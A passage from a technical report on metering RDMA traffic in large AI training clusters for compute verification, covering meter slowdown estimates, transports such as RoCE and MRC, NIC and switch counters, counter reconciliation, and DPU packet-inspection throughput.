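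Reordering can be as bad as loss, because a go-back-N receiver treats a packet that arrives early as a sign that the packets before it were lost. An inline meter that spread one connection's packets over several processor cores could therefore trigger resends without dropping any packets. Sending each connection to a single core prevents this, but it creates the uneven load that Amodo Design had to avoid in its tests.

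With selective retransmission, the sender resends only the missing packets, so at a loss rate of 1 in 1,000, resending uses about 0.1% of the link. The receiver needs memory to keep track of what has arrived. Nosrati and Ghaderi (2025), in *Predictive Load Balancing for RDMA Traffic*, calculate that a full reordering buffer at 100 Gb/s takes 0.1 MB per connection, while NVIDIA's older ConnectX-5 card has only about 2 MB on the chip. Araujo and colleagues implemented selective retransmission at 400 and 800 Gb/s on newer cards (NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, AMD's Pollara and Vulcano, and Thor Ultra) as part of a new transport called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC). Because selective retransmission is part of the transport, an auditor needs to know which transport a card is running as well as the card's model.

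### Estimating the slowdown

A rough estimate of what a meter costs a training job has one term for bandwidth and one for delay:

slowdown ≈ *E* × *b* + *n* × *d* / *T*

*E* is the share of step time spent on exposed communication, meaning communication that computation doesn't hide. *b* is the fraction of bandwidth lost, *n* is the number of messages that must be sent one after another in a step, *d* is the delay added to each message, and *T* is the length of the step. If exposed communication takes 20% of a step and the meter reduces bandwidth by 5%, the first term is 1%.

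The second term depends on the collective. In a ring all-reduce over 1,024 ranks (participating accelerators), a chunk of data makes 2 × 1,023 = 2,046 hops in sequence, so 1 µs of extra delay per hop adds about 2 ms. A tree all-reduce combines the arrays in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and sends the sum back down. With 1,024 ranks, data travels up ten levels and down ten, so the same delay per hop adds only 20 µs.

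Fully sharded training takes many more hops per step than training with a single all-reduce. Each GPU stores only a slice of every layer, so the GPUs must gather each layer before using it, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, and then sum and redistribute its gradients. Each of these three operations takes one trip round the ring, which is 127 hops for 128 GPUs, so a model with 100 layers needs 3 × 127 × 100 = 38,100 hops per step. Rings of this size are realistic, since Gangidi and colleagues note that the largest collectives involve hundreds of GPUs even in jobs that use tens of thousands.

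Mixture-of-experts models contain many specialised sub-networks, or experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Each expert layer needs one all-to-all to deliver the data to the experts and another to return the results, with two more in the backward pass. Suppose a model has 60 of these layers, spreads its experts over 64 GPUs and processes each step in 16 portions, so that it performs 3,840 all-to-alls per step. Each all-to-all counts as one message in sequence if every GPU sends to all 63 of its peers at once, or as 63 messages if it exchanges data with them one at a time.

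| Communication in one 6-second step | Messages in sequence | Added by 1 µs each | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ring all-reduce, 1,024 ranks | 2,046 | 2 ms | 0.03% |
| One tree all-reduce, 1,024 ranks | 20 | 0.02 ms | 0.0003% |
| Fully sharded training, 100 layers, rings of 128 | 38,100 | 38 ms | 0.6% |
| Mixture of experts, peers in parallel | 3,840 | 4 ms | 0.06% |
| Mixture of experts, peers one after another | 241,920 | 242 ms | 4% |

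The delay figures are closer to upper limits than to predictions, because collective libraries cut chunks into slices and forward the first slice while the rest is still arriving. This can hide a short delay, and computation may hide more. But if every card has an inline meter that delays traffic in both directions, a message passes through two meters and *d* doubles.

The same estimate can also turn an agreed limit on slowdown into a specification for the meter. Suppose the prover and verifier accept a slowdown of 1%, equivalent to losing 500 GPUs on a 50,000-GPU job. For the fully sharded job above, with 20% exposed communication, they might allot half of that slowdown to lost bandwidth and half to added delay. The meter could then take at most 2.5% of the bandwidth and add at most 0.8 µs per message. Under go-back-N with a 10 µs round trip, losing about 1 in 5,000 packets would use up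 the whole bandwidth allowance.

### Why one slow card holds back the whole job

If one card in a ring is late, the next card has no data to pass on and must wait, and the delay spreads from card to card around the ring. No accelerator can update the model until the ring has finished, so one slow card delays them all, however fast the other cards are.

Rare faults therefore become common as a job grows. If each of 1,024 cards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a delay in a given step, the chance that at least one is late is 64%. With 10,000 cards it is practically certain.

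The same reasoning makes the loss limit of 1 in 5,000 far too high. At a loss rate of one in a million, a full 400 Gb/s link loses 12 packets a second, and go-back-N wastes only about 0.01% of its capacity. But 1,024 such links lose about 12,000 packets a second, and each loss stalls its connection for at least one 10 µs round trip. If no stalls overlapped and each held up the whole job, the job would be stalled about 12% of the time. Many stalls would overlap or fall where the job has slack, so the real figure should be much lower, but it could still be far above 0.01%. A specification for an inline meter should therefore limit the longest delay and the total number of lost packets across the cluster, because the average for one card can be low even when the job slows noticeably.

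### What tests and models have found

Training can absorb a modest loss of bandwidth. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) modelled the training of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on 96 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, under six ways of dividing up the work. When faults removed 25% of a link's bandwidth, the average slowdown was at most 1.8%. When they removed 75%, it reached 34.8%, probably because computation hides the smaller delay but not the larger one. The first term of the estimate works only for small losses, because a large one exposes communication that was hidden. These results are modelled, and a job that communicates more would tolerate less bandwidth loss. *OptiNIC* (Warraich, Imran and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which collectives took 50–70% of total runtime.

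Latency matters mostly for small messages. On an 800 Gb/s network of ConnectX-8 cards, Araujo and colleagues measured a one-way latency of 5.1 µs between servers on the same switches and 6.5 µs through a second tier. An extra microsecond would add 15–20% to the time for a tiny message but almost nothing to a large one. Gangidi and colleagues found that faster internal scheduling in Meta's upper-tier switches improved some small collectives by up to 15%. They also describe a new cluster that ran slowly although every congestion measure looked normal. Engineers eventually traced the problem to a switch software version that took longer to pass packets between ports. An inline meter could cause the same kind of slowdown, and congestion counters wouldn't show it.

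Variation in delay also hurts when it affects control messages. Meta's senders must wait for the receiver's permission before each transfer, and congestion was delaying those permissions. Giving them priority cut the 90th-percentile wait from 43 µs to 4 µs. A meter that queued these small packets behind large ones would bring the problem back.

The best direct evidence on loss comes from a test on 64 GPUs with 400 Gb/s Pollara cards. Araujo and colleagues ran a small inline program on every card that dropped incoming packets at random, then compared standard RoCE with MRC. In a ring all-reduce, RoCE performed poorly at 0.1% loss and was practically unusable at 1%. This is worse than the 11% and 55% in the table above, as expected when every stall can hold up the ring. MRC slowed little at 0.1% loss with large messages, but at 1% it reached only about a third of its intended throughput. In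 an all-to-all with large messages, even RoCE barely slowed at 0.1% loss, because each of its many connections had few packets in flight and the others kept working while one recovered.

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) gives a baseline for how uneven training is without a meter. In traces from a production cluster, 42.5% of jobs had stragglers (workers that fall behind), and the delays wasted 10.4% of all allocated GPU hours. In jobs running at less than a third of their proper speed, fewer than 3% of the workers caused the slowdown, usually through slow computation rather than network problems. An operator could easily mistake a slowdown caused by a server for one caused by a meter, or the reverse.

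In simulations for *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025), the time to complete a collective also varied by up to 10% with packet size, and each case had a best size. A verifier shouldn't assume that the operator can change the packet size to suit a meter without slowing the job.

Other researchers have tested whether training needs every packet. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 64 Intel Gaudi 3 accelerators while discarding data without resending it. Validation perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts new text) was 1.2% worse at 10% loss and 6.7% worse at 40%. Warraich and colleagues built a transport whose receivers stop waiting for missing data after a time limit, and reached a given accuracy twice as fast on two public clouds. These results measure how well training tolerates missing data, but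 they don't make a meter that drops packets safe on standard RoCE, which stops and resends lost data whether or not the model needs it.

### Transports that expect loss

Standard RoCE keeps each connection on one path. Newer transports spread each connection's packets over many paths (packet spraying) and are built to accept loss and reordering. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes the industry standard, Ultra Ethernet. The sender puts an "entropy value" in each packet, usually in the UDP source port field. Switches use this value to choose among equally good routes, so changing it can change the path. Ultra Ethernet doesn't need PFC. A switch with a full buffer may instead cut a packet down to its headers and forward those quickly, so the receiver can immediately request the missing data.

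MRC uses similar ideas but keeps more of RoCE, and OpenAI and Microsoft run it in their largest training clusters. According to *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026), standard RoCE is still the dominant open standard in production AI clusters, so a meter may have to handle either MRC or standard RoCE. Meta (2026) has designed another transport, MetaRoCE, which kept about 86% of its throughput at 1% loss on a 64-node AMD cluster. This figure isn't directly comparable with the third that MRC kept, because Meta gives neither the link speed nor the message size.

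These transports can also tolerate larger faults. During a 50,000-GPU training run on MRC, a faulty optical component repeatedly interrupted the links of three active servers for about a minute. Job throughput fell by about 25% and then recovered, without a crash. Isolated errors in an inline meter would probably do less damage on such a network than on standard RoCE.

However, spraying makes the verifier's work harder. An MRC connection typically uses 128 to 256 paths, so a tap on one link between switches would copy less than 1% of its packets. One 800 Gb/s card may have eight 100 Gb/s ports, each connected to a separate parallel network called a plane. Slower links are easier to tap, but recording all of the card's traffic requires tapping all eight, and the packets arrive out of order.

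The new headers partly make up for this. Every MRC data packet carries the destination memory address and access key, which standard RoCE puts only in the first packet of a write. A flag also marks resent packets, so a meter can avoid counting the same data twice. Ultra Ethernet has a 24-bit job identifier, which RoCE lacks. However, the operator's software assigns it, and the transport's encryption can hide it from a tap.

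A faulty meter could affect MRC by adding irregular delays or by slowing one of its planes. Some versions of MRC let the receiving card report its own processing time, so that the sender doesn't count it as network delay. They make no such allowance for a separate box in the cable, so irregular delays there could look like congestion. MRC also keeps its planes evenly loaded, so if a meter reduced one of eight planes from 100 to 80 Gb/s, the others would tend to fall to the same rate, and the card's total would drop from 800 to about 640 Gb/s.

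Lost packets also create a problem for the verifier. When a packet disappears and no trimmed header arrives in its place, MRC assumes that the path has failed and moves the traffic to other paths until test packets get through on the failed one. If a meter between switches drops packets, the job may hardly slow down, but its traffic will move to links that the meter doesn't cover.

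## Counting bytes and connections with hardware counters

Counting is the metering function least likely to slow a training job, because the card's pipeline already has to read each packet's headers and length to decide where the packet goes. The card can update the totals without copying the packet or using the processor cores. Software reads the totals later, so slow reads make the numbers out of date but don't delay traffic.

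Operators already use these counters to find faults, so a verifier wouldn't need new hardware to get them. Choosing the right counters is harder, and so is checking their values, because the operator's own software usually reads them.

### What each counter covers

Physical port counters cover all traffic that crosses a port. The Linux kernel documentation's *Ethtool counters* (2023), which describes NVIDIA's cards, lists counters for bytes and packets in each direction and for received packets by size. A RoCE packet with a 4,096-byte payload falls in the 4,096–8,191 byte range, and an acknowledgement in the 65–127 byte range. The card also keeps separate totals for each of eight priority classes. If the operator gives RDMA its own class, the totals for that class roughly isolate the training traffic, but the operator can also move traffic to another class.

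A verifier who read only the server's ordinary network statistics could miss nearly all the training traffic. NVIDIA's *NIC Health Monitor*, the documentation for a GPU cluster monitoring tool, explains that RoCE cards count RDMA and TCP/IP traffic separately. When the tool's developers sent pings through a RoCE interface, the RDMA data counters stayed at zero.

Linux can also count the RDMA traffic of one connection or one program. According to the *rdma-statistic* manual page, an administrator can attach a queue pair to a counter by hand or have the system group new queue pairs by process or type. *Add optional-counters binding support* (Romanovsky, 2025), a patch series submitted for NVIDIA cards, lets these groups count RDMA bytes and packets sent and received. A verifier could use these counts to total the RDMA traffic of each training process on a server. The automatic mode covers only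 queue pairs that programs create after the administrator switches it on, so a meter started halfway through a job would miss the existing connections.

The pipeline's matching rules, such as one that matches all packets between two addresses, can have counters too. On BlueField cards, software installs these rules through NVIDIA's DOCA Flow library, and many switches offer something similar. *RDMA/mlx5* (Bloch, 2018) made it possible to attach one counter to several rules, which would give a verifier a single total for a group of servers.

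Rule counters can cover RDMA traffic that the card handles entirely in hardware, because the embedded switch matches those packets too. The Linux driver also has a separate set of rule tables for RDMA. *RDMA/counter* (Landau, 2021) introduced optional counters that an administrator can switch on and off. Other patches in the same series put counters into the RDMA tables and let rules match the type of operation. A rule in the tables for ordinary traffic may miss RDMA, so an auditor should send a known amount of RDMA data and check that the counter rises by that amount.

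Landau says the counters are optional partly because some might reduce performance. Others can't run at the same time. The patch doesn't quantify any loss, so a test should compare the job's speed with the counters on and off.

Congestion and retransmission counters help explain the other totals. They record congestion marks, time spent paused, timeouts and resent packets. NVIDIA describes a language-model job on its Israel-1 supercomputer whose bandwidth kept dropping. A BlueField-3 counter showed many retransmissions, and switch counters showed that they came from errors on one port. Bandwidth recovered when engineers disabled that port.

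| Counter | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical port | All bytes and packets in each direction | Which connection, process or job they belong to |
| Priority class | Bytes and packets in one of eight classes | Traffic the operator puts in another class |
| RDMA total for a port | RDMA apart from other traffic | Which connection or job it belongs to |
| Queue pair or process | RDMA traffic of one connection or program | Queue pairs with no counter attached |
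| Rule | Packets with chosen header values | Packets that arrive before software installs the rule |
| Congestion and retransmission | Marks, pauses, timeouts and resends | The amount of useful data |

### When a counter wraps

A counter wraps to zero when it passes its maximum value. A 32-bit byte counter can count 4.29 GB, which a full 400 Gb/s link delivers in 86 milliseconds. If software read the counter once a second, it would wrap 11 or 12 times between readings, and the verifier couldn't tell which. A 64-bit counter would last 11.7 years. At 800 Gb/s these times halve, to 43 milliseconds and 5.8 years.

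Packet counters wrap more slowly than byte counters. On a full 400 Gb/s link, a 32-bit packet counter wraps after six minutes with 4,096-byte payloads and after seven seconds with minimum-size frames.

Software can bring the problem back even when the hardware counter has 64 bits. NVIDIA's *DOCA Telemetry Diag*, the guide to a library for sampling counters on the card, describes a compact output format with 32-bit values. A program that used this format for byte totals would need a reading at least every 86 milliseconds. Totals can also be wrong if a program misreads the units. NVIDIA warns that the main RDMA data counters on its cards count in units of four bytes, so a program that treated the values as bytes would report a quarter of the traffic.

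### How many connections a card can count

A port has a fixed set of counters, but each added rule counter takes up more memory. The evidence on how many rule counters a card can hold comes mostly from NVIDIA's user forum and doesn't establish a maximum for any 400 Gb/s card.

| Card | Report | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| BlueField-2, 100 Gb/s | A forum reply promises over 100,000 rules, matched correctly at any speed | A claim without a measurement |
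| ConnectX-6 Dx, up to 200 Gb/s | Counts repeat after about 65,500 rules | A limit in the card or its software, on one user's system |
| BlueField-3 | 45,876 rules in hardware at once | A minimum, with no sign of the maximum |

The BlueField-2 claim answers a question Kyle asked in *How to test flow matching performance properly*, and the BlueField-3 number comes from a listing dickens.yeh posted in *BF3 Offload Limitations and Capacity Tuning for Improved Performance*. The ConnectX-6 Dx report should worry a verifier most, because the card gave false totals that looked normal, whereas refusing to add more rules would have revealed the limit. In *Mellanox ConnectX-6 Dx counter action limit*, a user created 65,536 rules, each with its own counter, and sent traffic that matched only one of them, but the same count also appeared under a second rule.

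Honest training needs far fewer rules. A card in a 1,024-card cluster has 1,023 possible peers, so even with eight queue pairs for each, it would have to count 8,184 connections. A prover could open many more to exhaust the counters. The verifier could then count per address instead of per connection, and add a final rule that counts everything the other rules miss.

Large tables may also slow the card. Rules and connection records that don't fit on the chip sit in slower memory, and the card fetches them when a packet needs them. If a fetch took one microsecond, 12 full-size packets would arrive on a 400 Gb/s link in the meantime, so the card would have to work on many packets at once to keep up. NVIDIA provides counters for hits and misses in the card's cache but doesn't state how much delay a miss adds. A tester could add rules until misses rise and check whether the packet rate falls.

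Speed depends on how the rules are arranged as well as how many there are. According to a forum reply in *Hops meaning in DOCA Flow Tune*, a received packet typically goes through two or three matching steps on ConnectX-6 Dx and older cards, but may go through tens on BlueField-3. A speed measured with one simple rule may therefore not hold for a real set of metering rules.

The closest speed measurement is NVIDIA's own test, run below 400 Gb/s and reported in *Accelerating Cloud Networking the Right Way*. A ConnectX-6 Dx that tracked connections in hardware stayed above 90% of line rate with packets as small as 1 KB. The test used ordinary network traffic over 4 and 16 connections, so it is weak evidence for how a card would perform with RDMA at 400 Gb/s or with tables of thousands of rules.

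Traffic can pass while a rule is being added. *Initialization of Hardwarecounters or Recirculation of packets for Flow Connection Tracking* describes a user's setup in which software created a rule when it received the first packets of a new connection, so the connection's counter missed those packets. At 400 Gb/s, a delay of one millisecond could leave out 50 MB. The verifier can avoid this by installing rules before the job starts, and the port counter still includes any packets that the connection's counter misses.

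### How often to read the counters

A running total includes every byte sent between readings but doesn't record when each one was sent. The table shows how the 120-millisecond burst calculated from Scher and Thiergart's example would look at four reading intervals. On a 400 Gb/s link, the burst would come once every 6.2 seconds. The storage figures assume 1,024 cards, one byte counter in each direction and 16 bytes per reading (eight for the time and eight for the value).

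| Interval | Appearance of the burst | Most data between readings | Storage per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Two or three bursts blend into an average of about 2% of the link | 750 GB | 0.19 GB |
| 1 second | One reading of 12%, or two that add up to 12% | 50 GB | 2.8 GB |
| 5 milliseconds | About 24 readings at full speed | 250 MB | 570 GB |
| 100 microseconds | About 1,200 readings at full speed | 5 MB | 28 TB |

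A verifier could read the counters every 15 seconds to compare a job's total traffic with its declared workload. Checking the length and regularity of bursts would require readings at millisecond intervals. Storing those continuously for every port takes a lot of space, so the verifier might keep one-second totals for the whole cluster and take finer readings on randomly chosen ports.

Actual records can be much larger than 16 bytes. NVIDIA's *High Frequency Telemetry*, a guide for its Spectrum switches, estimates that one counter on one port, read every 100 microseconds, produces about 90 MB in ten seconds. That is 900 bytes per reading, which would bring the last row of the table to 1.6 petabytes a day. The guide recommends compressing the data at the collector.

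Fine-grained readings have only recently become practical across a whole fabric. *Traffic Behavior in Cloud Data Centers* (2020), a survey, described one reading a minute as coarse and finer measurement on every switch as infeasible at the scale data centres had then reached. The detailed study it cites covered ten racks per application type over one day. *Collie* (2023), which searched for performance faults in RDMA cards, used vendors' tools that supplied counters once a second. Even *Do Data Center Network Metrics Predict Application-Facing Performance?* (2024), a study of a production network, grouped its data into five-minute periods, which hid short bursts.

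Newer switches send their counters without waiting for a request, which is called streaming telemetry. *How SONiC Powers the World's Largest AI Infrastructure* (Lu and Mahajan, 2026) describes this method in SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches. Its main example is the Fairwater AI data centre, whose network design supports up to 512,000 GPUs. The switch chip sends each port's counters at millisecond intervals, and the software stores them on the switch or exports them. Lu and Mahajan say the design works on switches with 512 ports, but they don't report its overhead.

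The overhead on the network should be small. A switch that reads two counters on each of 512 ports every millisecond, at 16 bytes per reading, would produce 16 MB of data a second, or about 0.0003% of its 51.2 Tb/s capacity. Even at 900 bytes per reading, the share would be under 0.02%. Most of the overhead is on the computers that collect and store the data.

NVIDIA's switches allow intervals from 100 microseconds to 12.75 milliseconds, with a default of 5 milliseconds, but don't support this mode on ports that use eight lanes. That excludes all the 800 Gb/s ports on a Spectrum-4 switch unless the operator splits them into slower ones. Streaming also stops after an hour at most and someone has to restart it, so a verifier who relied on it alone would have gaps in the record.

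ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 network cards can take frequent readings themselves, and their firmware can store the samples in a circular buffer until software collects them. In NVIDIA's example, the card takes a sample every 100 microseconds and software collects them every 500 milliseconds, so 5,000 samples build up between collections. NVIDIA recommends room for at least twice that number, or 35,000 if the software is sometimes six times slower than usual. When the buffer overflows, new samples replace the oldest. The verifier then loses some detail about how traffic varied during the burst, but not the total, which the next sample still includes.

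On BlueField-3, the collecting software can run on the card's Arm cores instead of on the server. However, in the card's single-owner mode, a second process can forcibly take control of the sampling. An auditor should test whether software on the server can take control from a meter running on the Arm cores.

NVIDIA's synchronised sampling mode does lose bytes, because it starts all counters at the same instant but stops them while the card collects each sample. If collection took 2 microseconds out of every 100, the meter would miss 2% of the traffic on a full link. A verifier who needs exact totals should use the ordinary mode, in which the card reads the counters at slightly different times. The delay between the first and last readings grows with the number of counters. If software took 100 milliseconds to read a long list one by one, the first value could be 5 GB out of date by the time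 the software read the last.

A complete packet recording gives the most detail. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) made one of RoCE traffic, with nanosecond timing, while four servers trained an image classifier. The servers' ConnectX-5 cards could reach only 50 Gb/s because half their PCIe lanes were not connected to the motherboard. A recording like this could help an auditor check a card's counters in a laboratory before relying on them in a cluster.

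### Why the totals are not the amount of training data

Port counters include packet headers. The received-byte counter on NVIDIA cards includes the Ethernet header and checksum but not the start marker or the gap between packets. A RoCE packet with a 4,096-byte payload therefore counts as 4,158 bytes, 1.5% more than its data. With 1,024-byte payloads the excess is 6%. For a byte total *B* and a packet total *P*, the verifier can estimate the payload as

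payload ≈ *B* − 62 × *P*

This overstates a one-megabyte write by only 16 bytes, because its first packet has an extended header, and adds 4 bytes for each acknowledgement. Newer transports such as MRC have longer headers, so they need a number larger than 62.

The formula can't remove data that the sender transmitted twice. Under go-back-N, even a loss rate of 1 in 10,000 can add 1% or more to the sender's total. The card's retransmission counters show that resends happened, but a count of timeouts doesn't give the number of bytes resent, and NVIDIA says timeouts also rise when a program on the remote server crashes. A prover could blame excess traffic on resends, so the verifier would want matching errors or drops on the switches.

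Counting the same traffic more than once causes larger errors. A packet that crosses three switches passes the sending card, six switch ports and the receiving card, so adding up every counter in the cluster counts it eight times. Some counters on a single card also overlap. According to the Linux kernel documentation, traffic that the hardware accelerates appears in both the general totals and the acceleration totals. The verifier should add up only one set of ports, such as the sending side of every card. At Fairwater, where each card uses eight planes, the verifier would add up eight ports per card.

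Traffic that never leaves the card can also unbalance the totals. NVIDIA's telemetry includes this loopback traffic in the received-byte counter but not in the sent-byte counter, so a card could seem to receive more than the rest of the cluster sent to it. The verifier can correct for this by subtracting the loopback traffic, which has its own counter.

Counter resets are the easiest way to lose a large amount of traffic from the record. According to NVIDIA, counters reset when the driver reloads, the device resets, the server restarts or an administrator clears them. According to Haddad's *RDMA/mlx5*, the optional RDMA counters also reset when an administrator removes both the byte and the packet counter for a direction.

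NVIDIA's monitoring tool detects a reset when a reading is lower than the one before, and takes the new value as the increase. Any traffic between the last reading and the reset is left out of the total. With one reading a second on a full 400 Gb/s link, that could be up to 50 GB. The tool misses the reset if the counter passes its old value before the next reading. On a full link, a counter reset after reaching 100 GB would pass that value again in two seconds, so readings 15 seconds apart could miss the reset. A reset is much harder to hide once the counter has reached a petabyte, because the counter would take more than five and a half hours to return to that value.

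### Reconciling the sender, the switches and the receiver

Every packet that leaves one end of a cable should arrive at the other, so the verifier can check counters against each other:

- On a cable, packets sent = packets received + packets the receiver discarded as damaged.
- In a switch, packets in + packets the switch created = packets out + packets it dropped or absorbed.
- Across the fabric, packets sent by all cards = packets received by all cards + losses, after the verifier has removed loopback and control traffic such as pause frames.

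Packets are safer than bytes for the switch and fabric checks, because trimming a packet removes bytes but doesn't change the packet count.

The tolerance for differences between the sender's and receiver's totals can be very small. If a card sends 100 TB in a day and the cable damages one packet in a million, the receiver's total is 100 MB lower. Reading the two counters a millisecond apart adds a difference of at most 50 MB at the start of the measurement period and another 50 MB at the end. The totals should therefore agree to within about 200 MB. If the card's software reported only 99 TB, the missing terabyte would be 5,000 times the tolerance.

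Synchronizing clocks matters more when measuring over short periods, because over 5 milliseconds a one-millisecond error equals a fifth of everything a link can carry. NVIDIA recommends the Precision Time Protocol for comparing switches. It keeps their timestamps accurate to about a microsecond, the time a 400 Gb/s link takes to carry 50 kB. The verifier can also take readings in the pauses between bursts, when the totals barely change.

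According to NVIDIA, RoCE traffic in a healthy Spectrum-X network spreads evenly over the links between switches, and an imbalance points to differences in configuration. A verifier could also look for links with unusually low totals, but would have to rule out innocent causes. For example, transports such as MRC move traffic away from failed paths.

Agreement between counters is good evidence only if the prover can't alter both. A prover that controls the software on the cards and the switches could subtract the same amount from each count. The verifier therefore needs at least one set of readings from equipment it controls or has inspected, such as the switches or the Arm cores of a DPU. It also needs a list of every cable, because traffic on an undeclared link between two servers would be missing from both sets of readings.

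## Inspecting packets with the DPU's own processors

Counters add up the traffic that matches a rule, but a rule can test only what the card's circuits can read and compare. For a more complicated test, a verifier has to send packets to software on the Arm cores or the datapath accelerator. Moving them there takes time and bandwidth, even before the software inspects them.

### The detour

RDMA packets for a GPU normally stay in hardware all the way to the PCIe bus. A rule that diverts them to the Arm cores would send each one on a longer route:

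1. The embedded switch matches the packet and sends it towards the Arm cores.
2. The packet crosses a second switch inside the card, which joins the network circuits, the Arm cores and the server's bus. Chen and colleagues put the delay of this crossing at about 500 ns.
3. The card writes the packet into the Arm cores' cache or memory, where a core finds it and reads the headers.
4. The core queues the packet for sending, and the network circuits fetch it back across the internal switch.
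5. The packet passes through the embedded switch again and continues to the RDMA circuits and the GPU.

The two crossings add about 1 µs before the core does any work. In the earlier example, the limit for the fully sharded job was only 0.8 µs per message.

The detour also runs short of bandwidth in two places. One is the link between the Arm cores and the internal switch. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, explain this problem in *FlexiNS*, which describes a later system that runs the RDMA transport in software on these cores. Every diverted packet crosses the link twice, once to the cores and once back. If the link carries 400 Gb/s each way, diverting one direction of a full 400 Gb/s connection fills the link both ways and leaves no room for the connection's other direction.

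The other limit is the card's memory bandwidth. In a simple version of the system, all traffic passed through the Arm cores' memory. The card wrote and read each direction's data once, so a link carrying 400 Gb/s both ways would need 1,600 Gb/s of memory bandwidth. BlueField-3 can sustain about 480 Gb/s of mixed reads and writes. In a test with 2 KB packets, the simple version reached 120 Gb/s, which is 30% of the link rate and a quarter of the sustainable memory bandwidth.

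The simple version also took 10.1 µs to return a 64-byte packet, 2.2 times as long as an ordinary RDMA card and about 5.5 µs more. If that extra delay is split evenly between the two directions, the fully sharded job, which sends 38,100 messages one after another in each six-second step, would run about 1.7% slower. A program that only inspected and forwarded packets might add less delay, because this one ran the whole transport in software.

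### What the cores can do at 400 gigabits

In their 2024 study, Chen and colleagues connected two servers through BlueField-3 B3220 cards, each with two 200 Gb/s ports, and measured how fast the cards' Arm cores, the cards' accelerator and the servers' own processors could send and receive packets. None of them could fill the link with 64-byte packets, but all three could with 1 KB packets, although the accelerator needed many more threads.

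The Arm result and the simple transport's 120 Gb/s are not directly comparable because the tasks were different. In the 2024 test, the Arm cores only had to receive packets or send them. An inline meter also has to pass every packet on to the server, which roughly doubles the data movement.

The accelerator is closer to the network than the Arm cores, so it returned a 1 KB packet fastest of the three. This advantage disappeared when the program read much of each packet or looked up data in an 8 MB table. The accelerator takes 910 ns to read the server's memory and 465 ns to read its own, which is at least five times as long as the Arm cores take to read theirs. All its threads together performed less than a quarter as many multiplications per second as the Arm cores.

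The accelerator's throughput also depends on where the packets are stored. It received 1 KB packets into its own memory at only about 50 Gb/s, and Chang and colleagues later measured 44 Gb/s. It could fill the link only when the packets were kept in the Arm cores' memory or the server's. The server's memory is an awkward choice for a verifier. According to *Employ SmartNICs' Data Path Accelerators for Ordered Key-Value Stores*, the setting that gives the accelerator access to it also disables the Arm cores. The accelerator can read the server's memory at only 7.2 GB/s, which is enough for every header on a full link but only about a seventh of the payload.

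That key-value study also gives newer packet rates. Accelerator threads that only returned small requests handled 44.9 million packets a second on a B3140L, one of the SuperNIC models, and about 76 million on a B3220. Lookups of popular database keys, which often needed only one memory access, ran at 39.9 and 48.5 million a second. A meter that looked up one connection record per packet would do similar work. At those rates, it could keep up with a 400 Gb/s link carrying 4,096-byte payloads, which is 24 million packets a second in both directions combined. With 1,024-byte payloads, one direction alone carries 45 million, which is too many for the B3140L and just under the B3220's rate. A meter would also have to write each updated total back to memory, so its real rate would probably be lower.

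In FlexiNS, Chen and colleagues had the Arm cores handle every header at 400 Gb/s. When the server sends data, an Arm core writes only the headers, and the network circuits fetch the payload directly from the server's memory. When data arrives, the card places it in the Arm cores' 16 MB cache. A core reads the headers, tells a copying circuit to move the payload to the server, and then marks that part of the cache as disposable so that the card doesn't waste bandwidth saving it to memory. If each packet stays for 10 µs, the cache holds only 500 kB at a time.

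This design filled the link with 2 KB writes over more than five connections, even in both directions at once. Its latency was 1.5 times that of an ordinary RDMA card. A verifier could add a meter for packet headers to it, but the operator would have to replace the cards' RDMA transport with software throughout the cluster. The Arm cores also never receive the outgoing payload, so they couldn't fingerprint it.

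FlexiNS conflicts with Wahlgren and colleagues' conclusion that BlueField-3 either can't place arriving data directly in the Arm cores' cache or has that feature switched off. The size of the buffers may explain the difference. A typical setup reserves 512 packet buffers of 4 KB for each of 16 cores. That totals 32 MB, twice the size of the cache, so each new packet pushes an older one out to memory. Even without the load from outgoing payloads, incoming traffic exhausted the memory bandwidth at 60% of line rate until the FlexiNS team discarded old packets from the cache.

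| Processor and task | Hardware | Packet size | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm cores send or receive | B3220, 2 × 200 Gb/s | 1 KB | Line rate | Chen and colleagues, 2024 |
| Arm cores run the transport, all data in memory | B3220, 2 × 200 Gb/s | 2 KB | 120 Gb/s | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
| Arm cores run the transport, headers and cache only | B3220, 2 × 200 Gb/s | 2 KB | Line rate | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
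| Accelerator receives into Arm or server memory | B3220, 2 × 200 Gb/s | 1 KB | Line rate | Chen and colleagues, 2024 |
| Accelerator receives into its own memory | B3220, 2 × 200 Gb/s | 1 KB | About 50 Gb/s | Chen and colleagues, 2024 |
| Accelerator returns packets | B3140L, 100 Gb/s test network | Small requests | 44.9 million/s | *Employ SmartNICs' Data Path Accelerators for Ordered Key-Value Stores* |

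None of these tests sent RDMA packets through software and then back into the card's RDMA circuits on their way to a GPU. An auditor would have to measure that path before approving an inline meter.

### Starting a transfer is easier than reading it

In some demonstrations, the Arm cores appear much faster than this. In *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload*, Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) ran a storage system's client on a server's processor and on BlueField-3's Arm cores, and compared the two over a 100 Gb/s network. With RDMA and 1 MiB blocks, the card matched the server, transferring about 6.4 GiB/s with one drive and 10–11 GiB/s with four, the latter close to the link's limit. With 4 KiB blocks, it completed 20–40% fewer operations than the server.

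Over TCP, the ordinary internet transport, the card did much worse. It read 1 MiB blocks from one drive at 1.6–3.1 GiB/s, while the server reached 5–6 GiB/s. It still wrote to four drives at about 10 GiB/s, so the weakness was in receiving data.

The gap between RDMA and TCP comes from how much work the cores do. To move a 1 MiB block by RDMA, a core issues one request and the card's circuits handle the 256 or more packets, so the core can fill a link without reading any of the data. At 10 GiB/s, that is about 10,000 requests a second. With TCP, software also has to process millions of arriving packets a second. A metering program that reads each passing packet also has to handle every packet in software, so a DPU's RDMA throughput is poor evidence that it can inspect traffic at the same speed.

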